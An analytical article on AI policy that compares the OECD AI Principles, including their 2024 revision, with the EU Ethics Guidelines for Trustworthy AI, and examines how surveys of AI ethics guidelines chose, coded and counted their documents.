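# The OECD AI Principles in comparative studies of AI ethics guidelines

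## The OECD and EU texts and how surveys compare them

The OECD AI Principles are five ethical principles for artificial intelligence and five policy recommendations to governments. They make up the main part of the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence*, which the Council of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) adopted on 22 May 2019. The OECD is a forum in which governments, 36 at the time, compare and co-ordinate their policies. It describes the Recommendation as the first intergovernmental standard on AI.

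It was far from the first set of AI principles. Morley, Floridi and colleagues (2019), in *From What to How*, placed it at the end of a list of more than 70 such documents that companies, governments and academics had published within three years, and saw an "emerging consensus" about their requirements. Other researchers tried to measure that consensus by counting the principles that the documents share. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) analysed 84 documents in *Artificial Intelligence*, and Fjeld, Achten and colleagues (2020) analysed 36 in *Principled Artificial Intelligence*, a report from the Berkman Klein Center at Harvard University.

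### The OECD principles as worded in 2019

Most of the principles are addressed to "AI actors", the OECD's term for organisations and individuals that play an active part in the life of an AI system, including those that deploy or operate it. The five headings, with the substance of each, are:

- 1.1, "Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being". Everyone with a stake in AI should steer it towards good outcomes for people and the planet. The examples include greater human creativity, less inequality and protection of the natural environment.
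- 1.2, "Human-centred values and fairness". AI actors should respect the rule of law, human rights and democratic values. Privacy, non-discrimination, dignity and labour rights all come under this heading. AI actors should also put safeguards in place, such as a "capacity for human determination", which in plain terms means that a person can step in.
- 1.3, "Transparency and explainability". AI actors should provide enough information for people to understand AI systems in general, to know when they are dealing with one, to understand an outcome that affects them, and to challenge an outcome that harms them.
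- 1.4, "Robustness, security and safety". Systems should work properly and pose no unreasonable safety risk, under foreseeable misuse as well as in normal use. AI actors should keep data and decisions traceable, and should manage risks, including risks to privacy, throughout a system's life.
- 1.5, "Accountability". In a single sentence, this principle makes AI actors answerable for the proper functioning of their systems and for respecting the other four principles.

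Under each of Principles 1.2 to 1.5, what AI actors should do depends on the context and the state of the art. This leaves a good deal of room for judgement about what a given company or agency has to do.

The recommendations are for governments, which should invest in AI research and development, foster a digital ecosystem for AI, shape a policy environment that supports AI, build human capacity and prepare for changes in the labour market, and co-operate internationally. Much of this is economic policy. For instance, governments should encourage investment in open datasets, consider letting developers test systems in controlled environments, and support workers displaced by AI.

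All 36 OECD members and six other countries (Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania) adopted the text, for a total of 42. Malta and Ukraine had joined them by 2020. An OECD Recommendation is soft law, which is meant to guide conduct but is not legally binding. The OECD said in 2020 that practice gives Recommendations "great moral force" and that countries should do their utmost to carry them out. A member that does not intend to do so usually abstains from the adoption, though no rule requires this.

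More than 50 experts from government, business, trade unions, civil society and academia worked on the proposals that became the OECD text, meeting four times between September 2018 and February 2019. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *What are the OECD Principles on AI?*, two of them, Ryan Budish and Urs Gasser, worked at the center, which later published the report by Fjeld and colleagues. The responsible OECD committee approved a final draft in mid-March 2019, about three weeks before the final EU guidelines appeared.

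Trade and digital economy ministers of the G20 (2019), a group of large economies, met in Tsukuba, Japan, on 8 and 9 June 2019 and annexed a set of "G20 AI Principles" to their statement, which describes the annex as non-binding. The annex repeats the OECD's five principles word for word, apart from American spelling, and a footnote gives the OECD text as the source. The ministers supported the principles but only took note of the annex's recommendations. Their endorsement extended the wording to countries that had not adhered to the OECD Recommendation, including China and India. Fjeld and colleagues counted the OECD and G20 texts as separate documents, although the G20 principles were not written independently.

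### What the 2024 revision changed

The OECD Council has amended its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) twice. On 8 November 2023 it updated the definition of an AI system, partly to make clear that the text covers generative AI, which produces "content" as well as predictions and decisions. On 3 May 2024 it revised the principles.

The heading of Principle 1.2 now reads "Respect for the rule of law, human rights and democratic values ...". No heading mentioned privacy in 2019, but the text named it in the body of 1.2, among the risks to manage under 1.4, and in the recommendation on open datasets. Someone who compared only headings would have wrongly concluded that the OECD had left privacy out in 2019.

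The body of Principle 1.2 also changed. It now covers misinformation and disinformation amplified by AI, and it replaces "human determination" with "human agency and oversight", which is also the name of the first requirement in the EU guidelines. Principle 1.1 now explicitly mentions environmental sustainability.

Under Principle 1.3, AI actors should now inform people about a system's capabilities and limitations. They should also give plain information about how a system reached its result, but only "where feasible and useful", a condition absent from the 2019 text.

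Traceability and risk management moved from Principle 1.4, on safety, to Principle 1.5, on accountability, which grew from one sentence to three paragraphs. Principle 1.4 gained a provision that people should be able to override, repair or shut down a system that risks causing undue harm, and another on the integrity of information.

Any survey from 2019 or 2020 that covers the OECD text uses the earlier wording. Traceability has since moved, which can confuse later comparisons because a researcher who sorts provisions by heading would put it under safety in the 2019 text and under accountability in the current one.

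### The EU expert group guidelines

The European Commission, the EU's executive body, appointed a High-Level Expert Group on AI, which presented its Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI on 8 April 2019. The group had released a first draft in December 2018 and received more than 500 comments (European Commission, *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI*, 2019). Like the OECD text, the guidelines are soft law, but they differ in origin because an independent group of experts wrote them and issued them in its own name.

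For the group, trustworthy AI is lawful, ethical and robust, and the guidelines spell this out at several levels of detail. Ó Fathaigh (2019), in *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, sets out the structure of the 41-page document. At the most abstract level stand four ethical principles, which the group grounded in fundamental rights:

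- respect for human autonomy
- prevention of harm
- fairness
- explicability, which is roughly the demand that people can understand an AI system and get an explanation of its decisions

Below them come seven requirements that an AI system should meet:

- human agency and oversight: people can make informed decisions and keep control of the system
- technical robustness and safety: the system is secure, accurate and reliable, with a fallback plan if something goes wrong
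- privacy and data governance: this covers the quality and integrity of data, and access to it, as well as data protection
- transparency: people know that they are dealing with an AI system and can get an explanation suited to them
- diversity, non-discrimination and fairness: developers avoid unfair bias and make systems accessible to everyone, regardless of disability
- societal and environmental well-being: AI benefits all human beings, including future generations, and is environmentally friendly
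- accountability: someone can audit the system, and people can obtain redress

The most concrete level is an assessment list, a set of questions that developers and deployers can use to check their own systems. Organisations tested it from June to December 2019, and the expert group published the final version in July 2020.

A researcher comparing the EU guidelines with the OECD's five principles first has to choose between the EU's four principles and its requirements. The choice affects the result. For example, privacy is named as a requirement but not as one of the four principles. Morley and colleagues used the four principles in their comparison table.

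### How a document survey works

In a survey of this kind, researchers first choose a corpus, the set of documents to analyse. They then code it by marking passages with labels such as "privacy", and count how many documents received each label.

There is no complete list of AI ethics guidelines, and scholarly databases do not index them. Jobin and colleagues therefore carried out a scoping review, a study that maps the literature on a subject using a stated search procedure. They searched the web and accepted documents in English, German, French, Italian or Greek that came from an institution, referred to AI in the title or description, and took a moral position on what people should do. They stopped adding documents on 23 April 2019, so their 84 documents do not include the OECD text, which appeared a month later. Other researchers prefer purposive sampling, in which they choose documents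 for their influence and variety and do not try to collect them all.

Coding involves most of the judgement in these surveys. In the review by Jobin and colleagues, one researcher attached 3,457 codes to passages in the documents, of which 1,180 concerned ethical principles. Two researchers then sorted the codes into thirteen broader categories and merged these into eleven. For example, "transparency" included terms such as explainability, understandability and disclosure, while "justice and fairness" included non-discrimination, inclusion, redress and the possibility of challenging a decision.

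The last item of OECD principle 1.3, in its 2019 wording, says that people adversely affected by an AI system should be able to "challenge its outcome based on plain and easy-to-understand information" about the factors and logic behind it. Under the labels that Jobin and colleagues used, "easy-to-understand information" belongs to transparency and "challenge" belongs to justice and fairness. The item therefore gets two labels, whereas a coder who went by the OECD's heading, "Transparency and explainability", would have recorded only transparency.

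Each document counts at most once toward each label, however often the idea comes up. Jobin and colleagues found transparency in 73 of their 84 documents. If the OECD text had been in the corpus, the sentence about challenging an outcome would have been enough to add one to the total for transparency and one to the total for justice and fairness. Further passages on either subject would not have changed those totals.

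### What a count of mentions leaves out

The totals therefore do not measure how important a principle is, either to a document's writers or in general. The corpus of Jobin and colleagues includes an Intel white paper that is entirely about privacy, and it adds one to the total for privacy. The 2019 OECD text, which refers to privacy only briefly a few times, would also have added one, and so would the 2024 text, which has privacy in a heading. A web page on which a company states its values also counts the same as a text that 42 governments negotiated.

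The breadth of a label can also affect how often a survey finds it. Jobin and colleagues group some sixteen terms under "justice and fairness", which they found in 68 documents, but only one under "dignity", which they found in 13. Some of that gap may come from the difference in the number of terms. A principle can also be frequent because it serves other principles. Jobin and colleagues mention an argument that transparency is less an ethical principle in its own right than a condition for acting on others, and they suggest that this may partly explain why it appeared most often.

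The researchers read the guidelines that organisations published but did not examine whether the organisations followed them. Jobin and colleagues note that it remains unclear who should enforce ethical oversight and how institutions can comply with the guidelines. Morley and colleagues call the consensus "fragile" because the principles have no legal grounding, so any country or company can switch to a more convenient set. They add that the sets use slightly different terms, and that nobody can be sure the authors meant the same thing by them. Surveys can establish convergence only in the narrow sense that many documents name the same principles. Qualifiers in the OECD text, such as the 2024 condition "where feasible and useful", can change what a principle requires without changing the number of documents counted as naming it.

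### The order of events

The review by Jobin and colleagues appeared in a journal, as *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines* (2019), more than three months after the OECD adopted its principles. A reader who goes by the publication date could easily assume that it covers them. The dates are:

- 8 April 2019: the High-Level Expert Group presents the EU guidelines.
- 23 April 2019: Jobin and colleagues stop adding documents to their corpus.
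- 22 May 2019: the OECD Council adopts the Recommendation.
- June 2019: G20 ministers endorse the principles in Tsukuba on 8 and 9 June, and G20 leaders welcome them at the Osaka summit later that month.
- 2 September 2019: the journal *Nature Machine Intelligence* publishes the review by Jobin and colleagues.
- 15 January 2020: Fjeld and colleagues date their Berkman Klein Center report.
- 3 May 2024: the OECD Council revises the principles.

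## Reviews of large document collections, from Jobin, Ienca and Vayena onward

Jobin and colleagues built their corpus in stages, starting from four "link hubs", web pages where other people had gathered links to guidelines. The Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit, kept two, and the researchers Paula Boddington and Alan Winfield kept one each. The hubs yielded 68 links. Thirty of these led to documents that met the criteria, and removing duplicates left 27.

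The team then searched Google for six phrases, including "AI principles" and "ethical AI", after logging out of their accounts and deleting their cookies so that earlier browsing would not affect the results. They opened each of the first 30 results for every phrase and followed up guidelines that were only mentioned in an article. In results 31 to 200, they looked only for the guidelines themselves. The searches found another 28 documents.

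They then followed references in the documents they had to other guidelines (citation chaining) until they found nothing new, which added 17 documents. While analysing the rest, they added 12 recent publications, up to the April cutoff, bringing the total to 84.

All six search phrases were in English, although the team also accepted documents in four other languages. Jobin and colleagues acknowledge that the corpus may lean towards English. US organisations issued 21 of the documents and British ones 13, together more than a third. The preprint gives 20 and 14 because it lists one American foundation under the UK. No African or South American country has a document of its own in the corpus, and these countries are represented only through international organisations.

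Some issuers also appear more than once, so the 84 documents do not represent 84 independent opinions. The list includes three reports from the AI Now Institute, a research institute in New York, and two successive versions of *Ethically Aligned Design*, from the engineers' association IEEE.

### Eleven labels and the disagreements under them

The team grouped the 1,180 codes that concerned ethical principles under eleven broad labels. It drew on the ethics literature for these, so some are technical terms, such as "non-maleficence" (not doing harm) and "beneficence" (doing good). Transparency was the most common, appearing in 73 of the 84 documents, followed by justice and fairness (68), non-maleficence (60), responsibility (60) and privacy (47). Each of the other six appeared in fewer than half of the documents: beneficence (41), freedom and autonomy (34), trust (28), sustainability (14),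 dignity (13) and solidarity (6).

Jobin and colleagues see a convergence on the first five, since more than half of the documents name each of them. But they also went back to the passages behind the numbers, and found that documents with a principle in common still differ in four ways:

- How they interpret it. For some issuers, autonomy is the freedom to flourish or to decide for oneself. For others it is freedom from something, such as manipulation or surveillance.
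- Why they think it matters. Most present transparency as a way to reduce harm and improve AI, but some want it for legal reasons or to win trust, and a few connect it with democracy.
- What or whom it concerns. Depending on the document, the responsible party is the developer, the designer, an institution or the whole industry. Companies tend to write about benefits to customers, while other issuers have humanity or the planet in mind.
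- How to put it into practice. Data protection offices and non-profits mainly propose audits as a route to transparency, whereas technical solutions come mostly from companies.

The principles can also conflict. A developer who wants to remove bias from a system may need a larger and more varied dataset, which is hard to reconcile with giving people more control over their personal data. Jobin and colleagues found no agreement on which principle should take priority in such cases. I would give this part of the review more weight than the totals, since it concerns what people must do to follow the documents.

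### The OECD text is not among the 84

Jobin and colleagues list every document they reviewed with its issuer and country. The list includes the EU expert group guidelines, which had come out only fifteen days before the cutoff, but not the OECD principles. They mention the OECD only in the introduction, as one of several bodies that had convened an expert group on AI.

The journal received the manuscript on 23 May 2019, one day after the OECD Council adopted the Recommendation, and accepted it on 23 July. The researchers kept to their April cutoff during review. Only the cutoff excluded the OECD text, which met their other criteria: it is in English, has AI in its title, comes from an institution and takes a moral position. They included eight documents from intergovernmental or supranational organisations, including a 2018 statement on AI by the leaders of the G7.

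At least one later review wrongly includes the OECD Recommendation in the corpus of Jobin and colleagues. *Worldwide AI ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2023) lists it first among four examples of well-known guidelines in that corpus. The other three (the EU guidelines, the Montréal Declaration and a French strategy report by the Villani mission) are in the corpus. The mistake remains in the journal version of October 2023, which cites a 2020 reprint of the OECD text that was published after the review by Jobin and colleagues.

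### Adding the OECD text as an 85th document

One way to measure the effect of the omission is to code the 2019 OECD text with the eleven labels and add it to the totals. None of the published reviews did this, so the coding in the table is an independent illustration, not a finding by Jobin and colleagues. It follows the terms they list under each label.

| Label | Matching words in the 2019 OECD text | Without the OECD text (84) | With it (85) |
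|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | "transparency", "explainability" | 73 (86.9%) | 74 (87.1%) |
| Justice and fairness | "fairness", "non-discrimination" | 68 (81.0%) | 69 (81.2%) |
| Non-maleficence | "security", "safety" | 60 (71.4%) | 61 (71.8%) |
| Responsibility | "accountability" | 60 (71.4%) | 61 (71.8%) |
| Privacy | "privacy" | 47 (56.0%) | 48 (56.5%) |
| Beneficence | "well-being" | 41 (48.8%) | 42 (49.4%) |
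| Freedom and autonomy | "freedom", "autonomy" | 34 (40.5%) | 35 (41.2%) |
| Trust | "trust", "trustworthy" | 28 (33.3%) | 29 (34.1%) |
| Sustainability | "sustainable development", "natural environments" | 14 (16.7%) | 15 (17.6%) |
| Dignity | "dignity" | 13 (15.5%) | 14 (16.5%) |
| Solidarity | none | 6 (7.1%) | 6 (7.1%) |

Solidarity is the only doubtful case. The words "solidarity", "social security" and "cohesion" do not occur in the OECD text. However, under recommendation 2.4, governments should support workers displaced by AI and aim for benefits that are "broadly and fairly shared". Jobin and colleagues found that documents mostly mention solidarity in connection with the labour market, so a coder who went by theme instead of vocabulary might well count the OECD text under solidarity. The count for solidarity would then rise to 7 of 85 documents, or 8.2%.

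Adding the OECD principles to the 84 documents cannot change any principle's share by much more than one percentage point. If a share p of the 84 documents name a principle, one more document that names it raises the share by (1 − p)/85, which is at most 1.2 points. The same five principles still appear in more than half of the documents. Adding the G20's copy of the OECD principles as well would bring beneficence only to half, at 43 out of 86.

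Omitting the OECD text does little harm to Jobin and colleagues' review as a picture of the field, but it matters when someone cites the review for a claim about the OECD. The review can support the statement that most of the themes in the OECD text were already common by April 2019. Because Jobin and colleagues never coded that text, their review is not evidence that researchers compared it with other guidelines and found agreement.

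The table also does not show how documents counted under the same principle differ in what they mean by it. For example, the OECD text and the principles of the British software company Sage would each add one to the total for responsibility. The OECD text makes organisations and individuals accountable according to their roles, whereas Corrêa and colleagues cite Sage's principles as a case in which some of the responsibility falls on the algorithm itself.

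The OECD text would have added something new in one respect, because four South American countries adopted it and South America is one of the regions missing from the corpus. The table of documents by country would still have shown no South American entry, though, since the OECD would have counted as an international issuer.

### The 2020 update for the Council of Europe

Two of the three researchers, Ienca and Vayena (2020), soon produced a larger review, analysing 116 documents in *AI Ethics Guidelines*, a provisional report for the Council of Europe's committee on AI. The Council of Europe, which then had 47 member states, is a human rights organisation separate from the EU. Ienca and Vayena searched for documents in February 2020 and watched for new ones until 1 March.

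The OECD text had been public for nine months by then, but it is absent again, this time because their criteria exclude documents issued by intergovernmental and supranational organisations. The researchers almost certainly knew about it, since one of the four collections they searched was the Berkman Klein Center's report, which covers it. The new corpus also cannot simply be the old 84 documents plus 32 newer ones, because the old corpus included intergovernmental texts.

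The results look much the same. Transparency appears in 101 of the 116 documents (87.1%), justice and fairness in 97 (83.6%), non-maleficence in 84 (72.4%), responsibility in 79 (68.1%) and privacy in 74 (63.8%). Solidarity is again last, with 10 (8.6%). Privacy rose the most, by almost eight percentage points, while responsibility fell by about three. These changes may reflect new guidelines, but the exclusion rule and a few additional search terms, such as "confidentiality" under privacy, could also have contributed.

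Ienca and Vayena sorted their material into the eleven labels from the 2019 review and report that everything fitted. This supports the labels less than it may seem to, because a team that starts with broad labels can usually place most passages, and many of the documents were probably also in the 2019 review.

They also compared regions with an automated search, which treated a theme as present if a document contained at least one matching term. This is a low threshold, since even a passing mention meets it. Mentions of privacy and justice varied least between Council of Europe members and other countries. Documents from member countries put more emphasis on trust and solidarity than others did.

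Human rights are not one of the eleven labels but were counted separately. Some 62 of the 116 documents explicitly call for promoting or respecting them, or warn against violating them. The OECD text does so in Principle 1.2, so it would have belonged to this fairly narrow majority.

The geographic gap had narrowed only a little. Russia and Mexico now had one document each and China had three, but Africa and South America still had no independent issuer.

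### The review of 200 documents

Corrêa and colleagues, most of them based in Brazil, tried to correct this imbalance. They argue that researchers who want to describe a worldwide consensus should include as many viewpoints as possible and not select documents for their popularity. They combined two public inventories of guidelines, with 167 and 90 entries, removed the duplicates and searched the web for more. The resulting 200 documents come from 37 countries and are available in English, Portuguese, French, German or Spanish.

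Members of the team each read a share of the documents and recorded the principles in them, starting from a list based on earlier reviews. One person then checked all the work and merged similar principles. A principle kept its own label if it came up more than ten times and did not fit under another. This left 17 labels, including some that Jobin and colleagues did not have, such as labour rights, children's rights, intellectual property and truthfulness.

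According to Lab Manager's *Researchers Measure Global Consensus over the Ethical Use of AI*, transparency was again the most common principle, appearing in 82.5% of the documents, followed by security (78%), justice (75.5%), privacy (68.5%) and accountability (67%).

These figures cannot be compared directly with those from 2019 because the two reviews group principles differently. Corrêa and colleagues put safety, security, reliability and trustworthiness under one label, so their 78% for that label has no counterpart in the earlier totals. They also combine beneficence with non-maleficence. Jobin and colleagues counted safety as part of non-maleficence and gave trust its own label. OECD Principle 1.4, on robustness, security and safety, would therefore go under non-maleficence in the 2019 review and under reliability in the later one.

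The totals also depend on who issued the documents. Governmental institutions most often called for transparency (89.5% of their documents), private companies for reliability (87.5%) and civil society organisations for fairness (88.2%). A corpus with more company guidelines could easily have a different principle at the top.

The article does not list all 200 documents, so it is unclear whether the OECD text is among them. The team released the full dataset separately. Intergovernmental organisations account for about 6% of the documents, and the article gives NATO, the UN and UNESCO as examples. The OECD text seems likely to be included, because the team started from two large inventories, but the article reports no individual result for it. Anyone citing the review as evidence about the OECD principles would first have to look up the entry in the dataset.

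The review's documents are also older than its publication date suggests. Almost two thirds of them (64.5%) appeared between 2017 and 2019, so the review mostly covers the same wave of guidelines as earlier reviews.

The larger corpus also added little from the regions that had been missing, with seven documents from Latin America and one from Africa. Corrêa and colleagues suspect that the guideline format and the languages they could read partly explain the gap. They note that 17 of the African Union's 55 member states had laws on data protection and privacy, none of which would turn up in a search for AI guidelines.

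## The Berkman Klein Center's comparison of 36 documents

Unlike Jobin and colleagues, Fjeld and colleagues included the OECD text, so their report shows what it has in common with other AI principles. Jessica Fjeld, who led the study, explains how it began in the Berkman Klein Center's *Jessica Fjeld on a New Berkman Klein Study of AI Ethical Principles*. In early 2018, new sets of principles seemed to come out every other day. Fjeld recognised some of the shared vocabulary but could not tell how similar the documents were, and wanted "some kind of yardstick".

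### How the team chose and coded the documents

The team used purposive sampling, choosing 36 prominent documents from governments, companies, advocacy groups and coalitions of several kinds of organisation. A hand-picked set is easier to read closely and keeps obscure web pages from outnumbering the influential texts. However, the percentages describe only these 36 documents. A different selection could have given different figures, and researchers cannot calculate a margin of error for this kind of sample.

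The researchers coded the documents by hand. They built a list of principles as they read, fixed it at 47 after about 20 documents, and grouped the principles into eight themes.

*Introducing the Principled Artificial Intelligence Project* (Hilligoss, 2019) presented a draft of the results on 7 June 2019, well before the report, when the collection stood at 32 documents. The team had recorded up to 80 pieces of information about each, including its issuer, date, intended audience, geographical scope and principles. The draft already had all eight themes. The G20 text cannot have been among the 32 documents, because the ministers met on the two days after the draft appeared. The OECD text was sixteen days old, and if the draft included it at all, the team probably coded it with a list that was already fixed.

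A fixed list works well for checking whether a new document repeats what earlier ones contain, but less well for finding new subjects, because a subject absent from the first 20 or so documents has no label. For example, none of the 47 principles covers public investment in AI research, the subject of the OECD's recommendation 2.1.

The number of documents that referred to human rights also rose between the draft and the final report by more than the four added documents can explain. Hilligoss wrote that just under half of the 32 documents referred to human rights, which means 15 at most, so four more could have raised the count only to 19. The final report gives 64% of 36, or 23 documents. The team must have replaced some documents, coded some again or changed what it counted as a reference.

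### The eight themes

The table gives the share of documents that cover each theme. The numbers of documents follow from the rounded percentages.

| Theme | Principles in the theme | Examples | Share | Documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness and non-discrimination | 6 | prevention of bias, representative data | 100% | 36 |
| Privacy | 8 | consent, control over the use of data | 97% | 35 |
| Accountability | 10 | impact assessments, ability to appeal, environmental responsibility | 97% | 35 |
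| Transparency and explainability | 8 | right to information, regular reporting | 94% | 34 |
| Safety and security | 4 | security by design, predictability | 81% | 29 |
| Professional responsibility | 5 | accuracy, scientific integrity, multistakeholder collaboration | 78% | 28 |
| Human control of technology | 3 | human review of automated decisions, ability to opt out of them | 69% | 25 |
| Promotion of human values | 3 | human flourishing, access to technology | 69% | 25 |

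A document covers a theme if it contains at least one of the theme's principles, so two documents can share a theme without sharing a principle. For example, a document that calls for developers to limit environmental damage and one that calls for people to be able to appeal against a decision both cover accountability.

Themes with more principles also seem to appear in more of the documents. The four themes with six or more principles each appear in at least 94% of them, while the four with five or fewer each appear in 81% or less. This may be partly because a theme with ten principles gives a document ten chances to match. The team may also have drawn finer distinctions within subjects that came up very often.

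### The "normative core" and its caveats

Fjeld and colleagues describe a "growing consensus" around the eight themes and call them a "normative core". One of their reasons is that newer documents tend to cover all eight, which suggests that writers of such documents are converging.

The Berkman Klein team acknowledges that its scheme is subjective, and that another team could have drawn the lines between principles and themes elsewhere. It also mentions a principle in a Japanese document that fitted the scheme badly. One such principle hardly affects the percentages, but it shows that an idea can fit badly when it does not come from the documents the team used to build its list.

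None of the 36 documents came from Africa. Most of the early ones came from the United States and the EU, so the trend over time is hard to separate from the spread of such documents to other regions. Later writers could have borrowed from the early American and European texts, in which case the wider coverage of themes would partly reflect imitation.

The OECD text could also have counted twice toward the trend. Its 2019 wording touches on every theme, including the less obvious ones. "Human determination" fits human control, and the call for "multi-stakeholder initiatives" in recommendation 2.5 fits professional responsibility. This is an independent reading of the text, not a finding of the report. But if the team coded the text the same way, the OECD and G20 principles counted as two recent documents covering all eight themes, even though they share the same wording.

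The abstract also ends with the hope that the study will help "push the fractured, global conversation on the future of AI toward consensus". So the researchers wanted to bring about a consensus as well as measure one, and they did not think it was complete. Citing the report only for the "normative core" omits both points.

### What the coders found in the OECD text

Fjeld and colleagues refer to the OECD principles by name at several points in the report. These passages show which OECD wording they matched with which idea:

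- Privacy: they found it in the body of Principle 1.2, so they must have read beyond the headings. Other researchers have coded the OECD text differently on this point.
- Challenging an outcome: this comes from the last item of Principle 1.3. In the Berkman scheme the ability to appeal belongs to accountability, not to justice and fairness as in the review by Jobin and colleagues.
- Notice that AI is in use: Principle 1.3 says that people should be aware of their interactions with AI systems, "including in the workplace".
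- Accountability: Principle 1.5 ties it to an actor's role, the context and the state of the art. Fjeld and colleagues use this as an example of accountability that adapts to the setting.
- Regular reporting: the match is recommendation 2.5, under which governments should encourage internationally comparable metrics on AI.

The coders did not count the OECD text under "right to information" because they applied that label only where a document presents information as something people are entitled to. Principle 1.3 recommends that AI actors provide "meaningful information" and specifies what people should be able to understand, but it does not call this a right.

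This distinction is sensible because a person with a right can demand the information, whereas a recommendation leaves it to the company or agency to offer it. But because the label is missing, someone who looked only at the coding could conclude that the OECD had nothing to say about informing people, although that is the main subject of Principle 1.3.

The coders applied the label "regular reporting" less strictly. It suggests that organisations using AI should publish information about it at intervals, but the OECD passage on metrics is addressed to governments. That passage concerns data on AI research, development and deployment, and evidence of progress in carrying out the principles. It does not call for reports from companies or set an interval.

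The closing instructions of the OECD text require the organisation's digital economy committee to monitor how countries carry out the Recommendation and to report to the OECD Council within five years and "regularly thereafter". These reports are about the Recommendation itself, not about anyone's AI systems.

The match is weaker still for the G20. Its annex repeats the passage on metrics but leaves out the instructions to the OECD committee. The passage is also one of the recommendations, which the G20 ministers only took note of. Counting the G20 text under regular reporting therefore credits the ministers with a recommendation they did not endorse.

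### One text counted as two documents

The report includes a wheel-shaped chart with the documents as spokes. The OECD and G20 principles share a spoke because their wording is the same, but they count as two of the 36 documents in the percentages. Anything the team found in the shared wording is therefore counted twice.

Whether it is a mistake to count the OECD and G20 documents separately depends on what the figures are for. The G20 ministers made their own political decision, which brought in countries that had not adhered to the OECD Recommendation, so the documents should count as two when measuring how many bodies have endorsed a principle. They should count as one if the aim is to measure how many groups of writers arrived at it.

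The effect is easy to work out. Suppose that n of the 36 documents contain a principle and that the OECD and G20 texts are both among them. Merging the two leaves n − 1 documents out of 35, so the share falls by

n/36 − (n − 1)/35 = (36 − n)/1260.

The fall is larger when n is small:

| Theme or principle | OECD and G20 separate | OECD and G20 merged | Fall in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
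| Fairness and non-discrimination | 36 of 36 (100%) | 35 of 35 (100%) | 0 |
| Safety and security | 29 of 36 (80.6%) | 28 of 35 (80.0%) | 0.6 |
| Human control of technology | 25 of 36 (69.4%) | 24 of 35 (68.6%) | 0.9 |
| Regular reporting | 6 of 36 (16.7%) | 5 of 35 (14.3%) | 2.4 |

The double count does not materially weaken the claim that these themes are widespread. Without it, each theme's share of the documents would barely change. The order of the themes would stay the same, and even the two least common, human control and human values, would still appear in more than two thirds of the documents.

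Counting the OECD and G20 texts separately matters more for the rare principles. Merging them lowers the share for regular reporting by a seventh, and two of the six documents behind the original figure are the OECD text and its G20 copy. If a stricter coder decided that the passage on metrics is not about regular reporting, both would be removed, leaving 4 of 36 documents (11.1%). In the most extreme case, a principle found only in the OECD and G20 texts would appear in two documents (5.6%), as if two bodies had come up with it separately. If the texts were merged, it would appear in one of 35 (2.9%).

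Merging has the opposite effect on a principle that the coders found in neither text, such as the right to information. The number of documents containing it stays the same while the total falls to 35, so its share rises slightly.

### The center's part in the OECD expert group

Urs Gasser, then the Berkman Klein Center's executive director, and Ryan Budish, then its assistant director for research, were the two center staff in the OECD expert group. According to the center, Budish also led significant work there on the ethics and governance of AI. He has since moved to Meta. Fjeld and colleagues thank both men in the report.

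The center was thus involved in one of the documents that its researchers later compared. This matters particularly to readers who cite the report as outside confirmation that the OECD principles are in line with other sets. The center made the link public by announcing on its website that Budish and Gasser had taken part.

Gasser and Budish's membership of the expert group does not mean that they wrote the OECD text. The OECD names 55 members of the group, including the two of them among 13 invited experts. A Korean vice-minister chaired it. The group's job was to work out what the principles should cover, and the OECD says its work "informed" the draft Recommendation. The digital economy committee then wrote the draft, drawing on the group's final document and consulting other OECD bodies, before the Council adopted it.

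The report's acknowledgement of Budish and Gasser does not show that the coding favoured the OECD. Neither is among the report's five authors, and being thanked does not mean having coded any of the documents. The coders also did not consistently favour the OECD text, as they were generous to it on regular reporting but strict on the right to information. Readers can check the decisions against the OECD text, which is public and only a few pages long.

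The OECD's expert group included people from IBM, Microsoft, IEEE, the international trade union federation UNI Global Union and the European Commission, all of which have documents in the Berkman sample. Any agreement between those documents and the OECD principles may be partly due to people who worked on both.

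## Side-by-side comparisons of the OECD principles, the EU guidelines and other sets

Gasparotti (2019) compared the OECD principles with the EU guidelines and found "no major difference" between them. Gasparotti wrote the comparison, *EU and OECD Ethics Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence*, for the Centre for European Policy (cep), a German think tank.

Gasparotti started from the OECD's principles and looked for matching passages in the EU's seven requirements. The table below starts from the EU requirements instead, and is based on an independent reading of the 2019 OECD text rather than on Gasparotti's table.

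| EU requirement | Where it is in the 2019 OECD text | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | An example in the body of 1.2 | The EU text describes several forms of oversight |
| Technical robustness and safety | Heading of 1.4 | The EU text adds fallback plans, accuracy and reproducible results |
| Privacy and data governance | Lists in the body of 1.2 and 1.4 | The EU text adds the quality and integrity of data |
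| Transparency | Heading of 1.3 | The EU text adds a way to reach a human instead, where fundamental rights require it |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Fairness in the heading of 1.2, the rest in the body | The EU text adds design that everyone can use |
| Societal and environmental well-being | Heading of 1.1 | The OECD heading also includes economic growth |
| Accountability | Heading of 1.5 | The EU text adds audits, reports of negative impacts, and redress |

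All seven requirements have some counterpart in the OECD text, so Gasparotti's finding holds for the subjects the documents cover. It is weaker evidence about the obligations they set out, because the five OECD principles are broad enough to cover almost any provision on AI ethics. In Gasparotti's table, human agency and oversight appears beside provisions from four of the five OECD principles, and so does accountability.

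Under both the OECD principles and the EU guidelines, a bank that uses an AI system to refuse loans should tell applicants that they are dealing with AI and help them understand the decision. Under the OECD principles, it should also give rejected applicants enough information to challenge the outcome. The EU group calls for two safeguards that the OECD principles do not require. Independent auditors should be able to examine a system that affects fundamental rights, and people whom the system treats unjustly should have access to redress.

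### Human oversight and privacy

Human oversight is the first of the EU requirements. Its closest counterpart in the 2019 OECD text is the phrase "such as capacity for human determination", which gives one example of a safeguard, so a company could choose a different one and still follow the principle. The EU guidelines describe what oversight can involve, including deciding not to use AI in a particular situation and being able to override a system's decisions. Under these guidelines, the less humans can oversee a system, the more testing and the stricter governance it needs.

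Privacy is also an EU requirement, while the OECD's 2019 text mentioned it only in lists. The OECD already had a separate Recommendation on privacy, which the preamble of the AI text cites, and it wanted the new text to deal with issues specific to AI. Readers who compare only the two AI documents will miss this and may wrongly conclude that the OECD thought privacy unimportant.

### What only one of the texts contains

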